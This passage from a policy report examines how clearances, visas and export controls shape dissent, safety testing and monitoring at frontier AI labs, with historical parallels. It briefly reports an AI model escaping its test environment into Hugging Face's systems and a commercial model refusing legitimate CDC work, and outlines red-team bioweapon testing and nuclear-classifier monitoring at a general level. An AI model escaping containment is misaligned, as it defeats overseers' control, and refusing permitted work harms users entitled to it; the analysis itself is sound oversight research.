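Some people would say a clearance helps a critic. The colleague from Ohio has seen the model fail on real reports, so officials cannot dismiss him as uninformed. He can tell the program office that the model should not be used to compile lists of suspects and suggest a test that would settle the question. A petition by 600 people who have never seen the system could not do that. On this view, if a lab's skeptics all refuse clearances, only enthusiasts will be left to do its classified work.

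The argument is plausible for technical faults and has at least one well-documented precedent, at the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, an expensive surveillance program that they thought was inferior to a cheaper one. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators evidence. Their report supported much of the criticism, and the agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

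The critics had complained about waste and poor performance, which inspectors general are there to examine. In 2007 the FBI searched their homes during an investigation into leaks about a different program. In 2010 prosecutors charged Drake, who had also spoken to a newspaper reporter, under the Espionage Act. The case largely collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over his use of a government computer. His contact with the reporter makes this an imperfect example of punishment for using official channels, but the case still gives cleared engineers little encouragement to use them.

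Nobody has publicly documented a cleared employee at a frontier lab changing or stopping a classified use from inside. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because secrecy would also hide a success. The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's public refusal is discouraging, however, and an engineer who depends on a salary might reasonably expect officials to be no more patient with him.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

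The bill most likely to help employees at AI labs has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the same day, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed that as its latest action in June 2026. Twenty-two groups have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

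In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. The amendment still had to be included in the final text.

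The bill would forbid reprisals against employees who report lawbreaking, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most, because many dangerous uses of AI are legal. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The version in the defense bill would extend the federal protection to contractors.

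This bill would mainly help uncleared employees, a large group that currently has the weakest legal protection when warning about dangers that involve no lawbreaking. It would do little for someone who opposes a lawful use of a model that works as intended, and it would not permit the naturalized citizen to take classified evidence to a newspaper.

### Project Maven and the protests of 2026

If clearances and visas suppress dissent, protests at labs should have become weaker as classified work spread. The comparison usually starts with the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, which involved drone footage. Staff learned about the project through internal discussions and press reports. Google said its models used only unclassified data, so staff could argue about the details with colleagues who worked on the project. About 4,000 people signed a petition asking the company to cancel it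 and promise never to build technology for war. Google gave way in June 2018 and published principles that ruled out weapons.

A smaller protest that year was more directly about classified work. A group of Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which isolates a computer system from outside networks, because the company needed it to win sensitive military contracts. The engineers didn't need clearances to obstruct the plan, because Google needed their work before it could handle any secrets. Google now sells air-gapped systems, so its engineers can no longer obstruct it in this way.

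In late February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on February 27. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* later counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. Nolan reported a total of nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported almost 1,000. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models.

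The next table compares the main protests.

| Protest | Participants | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 at Google | End the project and never build technology for war | Google did not renew the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Almost 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies signed classified agreements |
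| Court brief, March 2026 | More than 30 at Google and OpenAI | Lift the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | One court ruled for Anthropic, another against it |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600 at Google | Refuse all classified work | Google went ahead |
| Union bid, May 2026 | 98% of voting union members at DeepMind's UK operation | End military use and let individuals refuse projects | Google declined to recognize the unions but agreed to talks |

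The February letter may have influenced the bans that OpenAI wrote into its Pentagon agreement. But OpenAI reached that agreement within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, and it also had commercial reasons to want the bans. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the letter mattered.

The signers of the court brief used their own names but acted in a personal capacity. They called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to MeriTalk. They took less risk than they would have by protesting against their own employers, because they were defending a competitor against the government and did not ask Google or OpenAI to give up revenue. Even so, a visa holder might have hesitated to oppose the government in court.

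More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their support made no visible difference. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reports that on April 28, the day after the letter became public, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended a contract that allowed "any lawful government purpose".

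DeepMind's British staff then tried to gain formal bargaining power. The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members there had backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people in London (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union did not say how many members had voted, so the percentage is weak evidence of support in the wider workforce. Staff wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

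*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that on May 20 Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and agreed to talks through a public mediation body. Google's spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. British law covers only those subjects when a union wins recognition by legal process, so such recognition would not by itself oblige Google to negotiate over military contracts. The right to refuse a project on moral grounds would help individual employees more directly, including visa holders who fear dismissal for refusing.

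### How much clearances and visas explain

When the February letter had about 450 verified signers, roughly half had stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Many evidently feared some consequence, but no published count separates signers by citizenship or visa. Anonymity is also common in protests unrelated to classified work. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, all unnamed, signed a letter about AI's effects on democracy, jobs and the environment (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

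A rough calculation shows that visas cannot explain most of the decline in signatures since 2018. About 4,000 people signed in 2018, or 4.7% of the staff of Google's parent company. In April 2026, 600 of roughly 190,000 signed, or about 0.3%, so the share fell by more than 90%. If 35% of employees held work visas, and every one of them who would otherwise have signed stayed silent, signatures would fall by only about 35%. Google also had many visa holders in 2018. The comparison exaggerates the decline in opposition, because the Maven petition circulated for months while Google signed its 2026 agreement almost at once, but visas would still not explain most of the gap.

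Secrecy explains the form of the April demand better than it explains Google's refusal. Google knew what the signers wanted, and better information about individual projects might not have changed its answer.

Google had far more to lose by giving in to its employees than in 2018. Maven was initially worth about $15 million, according to leaked emails from that year, although executives hoped for much more later. Since then, Google has removed the weapons language from its AI principles, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and made Gemini available to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. The government had also just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. Google's managers had to weigh an unhappy workforce against the possibility of the same treatment.

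Employees have also lost bargaining power for reasons unrelated to defense. Current and former Google staff told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position. A company that is already cutting jobs can more easily tolerate a few resignations. Google has also become stricter about protest. ItRESPONDED to the Maven petition with meetings and a change of policy, but in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Those dismissals showed all employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting, but visa holders would also have to find a new sponsor within 60 days.

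Some employees may simply object less than they used to. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people in the technology industry that democracies need advanced weapons, and people who joined Google after it resumed military work knew it did that work. Nobody has repeated the 2019 and 2020 surveys of AI researchers with the same questions, so the size of any change is unknown. Researchers could ask employees whether they wanted to sign one of the 2026 letters, whether they did, and what stopped them if they didn't, then compare the answers by visa status and clearance.

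## What the rules do to safety teams

A frontier lab's safety team tests models for dangerous behavior and abilities before anyone uses them, and works to make them reliable and controllable. The clearance and export rules affect these researchers more than most of their colleagues because, to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they have to ask it for weapons information and read the answers.

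Suppose the lab in the earlier example finishes a new model, which it plans to sell to the public and later adapt for the intelligence analysts. An American virologist, a Canadian biologist and a Chinese engineer test it for biological dangers. The engineer is the best of them at bypassing models' safeguards. She and the Canadian are on work visas, and none of the three has a clearance.

### Tests that produce controlled information

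*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how tests of AI models for biological weapons risks work. Testers ask the model to design pathogen sequences, write matching lab protocols and plan how to get the materials. They hold long conversations with it about ideas for weapons. They may also have it engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They then write up what the model got right and how easily they got past its safeguards.

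Controlled information can be disclosed at several points in this work. The virologist may put unpublished details into a question to see whether the model can supply the missing steps. The model's answer may contain such details even if the question didn't, and the written report collects the worst answers in one place. If the lab then builds a filter to block those answers, the people who build it need examples. Each time the Canadian or the engineer reads controlled material, the lab makes a deemed export.

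The EAR cover unpublished information about how to produce pathogens and toxins such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and can apply even to an informal conversation about how an AI model might help someone weaponize anthrax. Published information is largely exempt from both, but a lab's confidential test results are not.

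| Tester | If the EAR cover the answer | If the ITAR cover the answer |
|---|---|---|
| American virologist | May read it | May read it |
| Canadian biologist on a work visa | Often needs no license | Needs State Department authorization |
| Chinese engineer on a work visa | May get a license, case by case | Policy of denial |

The Canadian does better under the EAR because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. American companies can share certain biological technology with nationals of member countries without a license. India joined in 2018, so the researcher from Hyderabad would probably have the same advantage if she moved to the safety team. China is not a member. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude information about biological agents.

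Khawam and Schnabel conclude in Just Security that labs may have to keep some employees, especially Chinese nationals, out of tests of this kind. Their reasoning depends on the last row of the table. A lab often cannot know which rules cover an answer until the model has written it. For the Canadian, the lab can ask both the Commerce and State Departments for permission in advance. For the engineer, it may get a license from Commerce but cannot expect one from State, so a single answer containing ITAR data would put the lab in breach.

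Even if few answers contain ITAR data, a tester may still be likely to see one over a whole round of tests. If one answer in 1,000 contained such data, a tester who read 2,000 answers would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one that did (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The real rate is unknown, but these tests are meant to draw out the answers that the rules cover.

The engineer could still do most other safety work, such as checking whether the model deceives its users, and could probably work on the test with the harmless organism. But her particular skill is getting past safeguards, and the lab would have to do without it on the work where a failure could be most dangerous.

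The problem grows as models improve, because the more a model's answers would help someone make a weapon, the harder it is for a lab to argue that those answers merely repeat a textbook. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

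The EAR may also apply to cyber tests, though this is less certain. They cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and they define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that this definition arguably includes some of a model's answers. A foreign tester who asks a model to exploit a weakness in a program might therefore receive controlled technology, depending on what the model writes.

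Americans without a security clearance can also be excluded from testing AI models on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of these weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Courts have rarely tested this rule against private citizens, but an American without a clearance would still be unwise to collect a model's best answers on the subject.

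### Delays, lost expertise and the evidence for both

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a license can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests within weeks. A lab can delay the model, leave its foreign experts out of the tests, or go ahead without a license and risk civil and criminal penalties. Many of the leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European, so leaving them out could make the tests worse.

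The delay should matter less over time because both departments can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A lab that applied for the Canadian's authorization when it hired her might have no delay when the model was ready. Outside experts are harder to plan for. Labs use firms such as Deloitte and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An EAR exception that lets companies share some technology with allied governments for official biodefense work might cover the British institute, but it does not apply to ITAR data.

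OpenAI has told the government that the rules are an obstacle. In October 2025 its chief global affairs officer asked the White House for general authorizations covering exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work (Lehane, 2025). He wanted companies to be able to test models with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

Lehane's letter is evidence that at least one lab's managers took the problem seriously, but it was also a list of requests from a company seeking lighter regulation. Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department lawyers, so they probably know how officials would read the rules. The claim that the rules exclude Chinese testers is still a prediction, though a well-argued one, because neither they nor Lehane named a test that a lab had postponed or a researcher it had excluded.

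Because of the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, Anthropic cut off its foreign employees' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security. The cutoff would have applied to any foreigners on its safety team who were testing those models, even for honesty or political bias.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that export controls also give labs a reason to test, since a company may be liable for what its public model tells foreign users. But the rules also create uncertainty for American testers. The EAR forbid them to provide any service they know may assist the development of biological weapons, which, read literally, might cover a researcher who gets a model to explain such a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should not count, but the Commerce Department had not confirmed this when they wrote.

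### Government tests before release

The lab in the example may next give its model to CAISI, the Commerce Department center that assesses frontier models. The center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

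By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models would undergo tests in classified settings. NIST, which houses CAISI, said only that the agreements support such testing. Nobody has published how many of the evaluations were classified.

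In a classified setting, officials can compare a model's answers with what they know about real weapons programs, or attack the model with secret methods. But this excludes members of the lab's safety team who lack clearances, such as a virologist, an engineer or a Canadian citizen. They might learn that the model needs a stronger safeguard against one type of request without learning which answer alarmed the officials. NIST's announcement mentions feedback from evaluators and voluntary product improvements, but does not explain how much detail a lab's uncleared staff receive.

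Labs have good reason to want the government's knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains how the company judged whether the model had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, meaning that it could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not, but called the conclusion less clear than it would like. Its staff had a limited understanding of these states and their programs' capabilities, partly because of "information access restrictions".

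An uncleared team can measure what the model knows but not what a foreign weapons program lacks. If the program already has good virologists but cannot grow its agent in large quantities, a mediocre model that understands fermentation might help it much more than one that is brilliant at virology. Intelligence agencies may know what the program lacks, and a cleared researcher could ask them and then design better tests. This is the strongest argument for clearing part of a safety team, and Anthropic's admission shows that the gap is real.

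Sharing results with the government also carries a risk for the lab. The law firm HSF Kramer recounts that Anthropic gave officials a preview of its newest model before release and worked with them to reduce the dangers, but the Commerce Department still imposed the June controls. The firm questions how voluntary such reviews now are. Hoefer pointed out in Tech Policy Press that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to restrictions. A safety team that reports an alarming result cannot predict whether officials will ask for a better filter or bar the team's own foreign members from the model. Some labs may respond by reporting less, although no such case is publicly known.

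### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented example of classified knowledge improving a commercial model comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

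Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power stations, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team, which turned it into a classifier that labels conversations.

Anthropic could not share users' private conversations with NNSA or receive classified information from it, so the two tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, and NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

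Those figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were dangerous, since missing 5.2% of the dangerous ones produced errors in 3.8% of the total. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms among those 80 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to almost 4%. Hardly anyone asks Claude about nuclear weapons in real use, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

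When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic staff who were testing Claude with dangerous requests and didn't know the classifier was running.

Uncleared employees thus got a list, some examples and a check on their work. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's scores but not what NNSA's testers got out of Claude. If the list leaves out a sign because the sign itself is secret, Anthropic's uncleared researchers can't discover the omission and have to trust that NNSA would notice it.

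Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the project security theater. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she thinks the classifier protects against nothing because a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training cannot reveal them. However, a capable model might work out something sensitive by combining public facts. NNSA's year of test results might settle the disagreement, but Khlaaf and other outside critics cannot see them.

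The project also made part of Anthropic's safety work dependent on its relations with the government. In early March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court did not specify whether those orders covered the nuclear tests. An injunction suspended Trump's directive on March 26.

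Anthropic's 2025 system card for Opus 4.5 had a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. The table of contents of the September 2026 card lists chemical, biological and cyber tests but no nuclear section. Anthropic had reorganized its risk categories between the two cards, so the omission may be unrelated to the stop-work orders. But a contract dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons had put the company's access to nuclear expertise in doubt, at least briefly.

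### What a lab sees after deployment

Once analysts start using the model on classified reports, the safety team may no longer be able to monitor it at all. On Anthropic's commercial service, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

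An August 2026 order by Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats the following facts as undisputed. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. It neither runs nor supervises pre-deployment tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

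This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because it undercut the claim that the company could sabotage a military operation, but it is a serious handicap for a safety team. If Claude regularly confused two people with similar names in intercepted messages, Anthropic's researchers would find out only if an analyst noticed and somebody was allowed to tell them. The company told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. That praise is weak evidence that the model makes no important mistakes, because Anthropic cannot inspect those customers' work.

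Problems with a model are easier to find and fix when its use isn't secret. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A refusal is also easy to notice, whereas an analyst who receives a confident but wrong summary may have no reason to complain.

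Asking questions about classified use can also count against a company. An Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Anthropic's technology in a military operation. Emil Michael listed this questioning among his reasons for calling the company a supply chain risk. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the morality of the operation or something else. Anthropic's chief executive had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

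### OpenAI's cleared researchers

OpenAI says it has avoided this problem. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promises that cleared engineers will work alongside government users and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what people intend.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
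|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during use | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI says it runs and updates them |
| View of how the Pentagon uses the model | No direct view | OpenAI says it can check independently that its limits hold |
| Where the model runs | Pentagon or contractor systems | Cloud only, so not on a drone or other device |
| Basis for these statements | Undisputed facts in a lawsuit | The company's own account |

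If OpenAI's description is accurate, its safety staff are in a much better position than Anthropic's. Filters could run inside the secure cloud, and a cleared researcher could read a flagged exchange, work out what went wrong and improve the filter. But OpenAI gave this description while defending an unpopular deal. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had relied largely on executives' and researchers' posts on X to try to explain how it got terms the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The agreement was also still changing on March 3, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had added protections against surveillance but had not formally signed.

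OpenAI's account does not give the number of cleared safety researchers, and neither does Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, though it mentions staff with clearances. The number matters because people have to read what the filters flag. Suppose military users send 100,000 prompts a day, the filters flag 1% of them, and a careful review takes five minutes. Reviewing the 1,000 flagged prompts would take about 83 hours a day. Five researchers doing nothing else for eight hours could review 480. They could review every flagged prompt if the filters flagged only 0.4%, but less sensitive filters would also miss more prompts that should be flagged.

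The researchers' authority is just as unclear. "In the loop" could mean that a use needs their approval, or that they get a monthly report. OpenAI says that it keeps full control over its safeguards and could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but its account gives no individual researcher the right to stop anything. The contract also lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". If a researcher tightened a filter and it blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could object that OpenAI was withholding what it had agreed to supply.

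A cleared researcher who wants the company to act also has to persuade its managers, some of whom may lack clearance. She could tell them she considers a use dangerous but might have to leave out the evidence. In the earlier worked example, 39% of the teams had only one cleared member, and on such a team no colleague could confirm her reading of the evidence. OpenAI might respond by clearing a senior safety manager with the power to suspend a deployment, but it has not said it has done so.

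### Whether a few informed people can replace many

Clearances can give safety researchers better information but reduce the number who can use it. A simple calculation shows this tradeoff.

Suppose ten researchers test a model with unclassified material, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only four of them can join the classified program and they learn nothing useful there, the chance falls to 34%. If access to real reports raises each one's chance to 25%, the four have a 68% chance, slightly better than the original ten. The four match the ten when each has about a 23% chance, so the secret material would have to more than double each person's chance of finding the flaw.

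That might be realistic for a flaw that appears only in intercepted messages, which the larger group never sees. It is less realistic for a general fault, such as inventing sources, which shows up in any long document. The calculation also assumes that the researchers think independently. Four people with similar training may all miss the same flaw, and a rule that excludes most foreign colleagues probably makes a group's members more alike.

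A lab can avoid the choice by keeping the ten on the unclassified model while the four also study the classified version. If both groups look for the same flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to about 89%, although this counts the four researchers' time twice. The lab loses part of that benefit if it moves its best testers to the classified project without replacing them, and more if the four cannot tell the others what they find.

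Outside researchers also can't review findings that stay secret. Anthropic ran most of the tests for its September 2026 system card itself, but it published methods and results that other researchers can criticize. Outside evaluators, including the research group METR, also tested the model. Nobody outside the government and its contractors can examine the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov in the same way. If those tests missed a flaw that also affects the commercial model, an academic who might have spotted the mistake will never read the report.

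Officials can release an unclassified version of what they learn, as NNSA did with its list of warning signs. Anthropic planned to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar classifiers. But NNSA's staff tested Claude for a year before work on the classifier began, and in that time Anthropic replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with newer models.

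## What happened when other fields narrowed eligibility

Nobody has yet measured most of the effects that clearance and export rules may have on AI labs, but historians and economists have studied several earlier cases in which the US government limited who could do sensitive work or made some people afraid to do it.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project depended on people whom today's clearance rules would ordinarily exclude. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. The US government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October, and he became a US citizen in 1944. Hans Bethe led the theorists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had left Nazi Germany and became a US citizen in 1941. Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos with the British team and kept his Polish citizenship.

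Officials had doubts about some of these people. In 1940 an Army report advised against employing Fermi on secret work, but very few Americans knew as much as he did about nuclear reactions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied instead on fences, censored mail and strict limits on what each group could learn about the others' work. At least one senior American, the physicist Edward Condon, left partly because of those limits. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) recounts that he resigned as assistant director of Los Alamos after six weeks, having clashed with Groves over security policy and living conditions.

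Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen in 1942, gave Moscow detailed information about the bomb's design. So did Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who was also from New York, passed on sketches. The historian John Earl Haynes also discusses Clarence Hiskey, an American-born chemist, in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017). A rule that admitted only US citizens would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Fermi and let in the other three. Four cases are too few to show whether foreign staff were more likely to spy.

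A stricter rule in Britain kept Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, out of secret radar research at the University of Birmingham, so he worked on uranium, which seemed less urgent. In 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls, a German-born colleague, calculated that a bomb might need only pounds of the right kind of uranium, not tons. Their work helped start a secret project that proved more important than the radar research.

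The wartime program is good evidence that foreigners can do secret work, but a frontier lab could not copy its methods. Groves could read his employees' mail and restrict their travel, and no competitor was trying to hire them. Many of the foreigners had fled the governments that the United States was fighting. A Chinese engineer at an American lab today may have no quarrel with the Chinese government and may still have parents in China.

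### American physics after 1945

After the war, the government kept the secrecy and became much more suspicious of scientists. Scientists on classified projects needed clearances, and every federal employee had to pass a loyalty check. Congressional committees investigated scientists' politics, and many universities dismissed people who refused to cooperate.

Condon, who by then ran the National Bureau of Standards, became a prominent target. In March 1948, a week after the Commerce Department's loyalty board cleared him, the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Wang shows that the committee accused him of no specific wrongdoing. It cited his contacts with foreigners and radicals, his support for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, and a clearance that was pending only because of a backlog. In 1954 he left his job as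 research director at Corning Glass Works after the Navy suspended his clearance.

Kaiser (2007) writes in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War* that theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets. He counts more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who lost his clearance in 1954. Contact with one suspect could therefore damage a colleague's career.

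The most damaging case may have been that of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He had worked on secret American military projects during World War II while a Chinese citizen. In 1950 officials withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist ties, which he denied. He decided to return to China, but the government stopped him because of what he knew and kept him under partial house arrest. It let him leave in 1955, and he went on to build China's rocket program.

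China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and engineers in the late 1950s. Nobody knows how many years he saved it. But the United States lost a leading engineer to China, along with his 20 years of American training. Refusing to admit a foreigner to a project at least keeps its secrets from them, whereas officials pushed Qian out after he had learned many.

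American physics as a whole kept growing. By the early 1950s, universities were awarding roughly three times as many physics doctorates a year as before the war, helped by defense money and veterans' education benefits. The investigations did not visibly shrink the field, although it might have grown faster without them. They had a clearer effect on what physicists were willing to say. Wang describes officials looking for evidence of subversion among scientists who supported arms control or cooperation with the Soviet Union.

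Loyalty investigators mainly judged the politics of American citizens, whereas current rules sort lab staff by legal status first. A physicist who lost a clearance in 1950 could also do important unclassified work at a university, if one would hire them, but an AI researcher shut out of the leading labs would struggle to find enough computing power elsewhere to do the same research.

### Fear under the China Initiative

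Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors accused many academics of failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The initiative did not formally bar anyone from a job. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and about two dozen were prosecuted. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the cases had produced very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

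Investigators never contacted most scientists of Chinese descent, so any effect on them came mainly through fear. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, although 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

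These percentages are probably too high for the whole group. Professional associations and alumni clubs passed the survey on to their members, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm, although two similar surveys had comparable results. It is also much easier to think about leaving than to leave, and they note that only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists had returned to China.

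The published study counted departures by looking for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later gave only foreign addresses. Departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after the China Initiative began, according to SCCEI, a Stanford research center that summarized the study in *Reverse Brain Drain?*. By 2021, 67% of those who left went to China.

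That 75% is not the effect of the initiative alone, because departures had already been rising for years as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. The 2022 version of the study gives yearly counts of scientists who moved to China, which allow a rough check. The last two columns of the next table extend the 2010–2018 trend, one by adding the same number of people each year and the other by applying the same percentage growth.

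| Field | Moved in 2010 | Moved in 2018 | Moved in 2021 | 2021 projection, same yearly number | 2021 projection, same percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 516 | 611 |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 491 | 593 |

In engineering and computer science, the group closest to AI, 20 to 57 more people moved to China in 2021 than expected from the earlier trend, while in life science fewer did. The pandemic probably held down all the 2021 numbers, because China had nearly closed its borders. The initiative may well have pushed people out, but these counts aren't enough to show that it caused most of the increase.

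### Research output and careers

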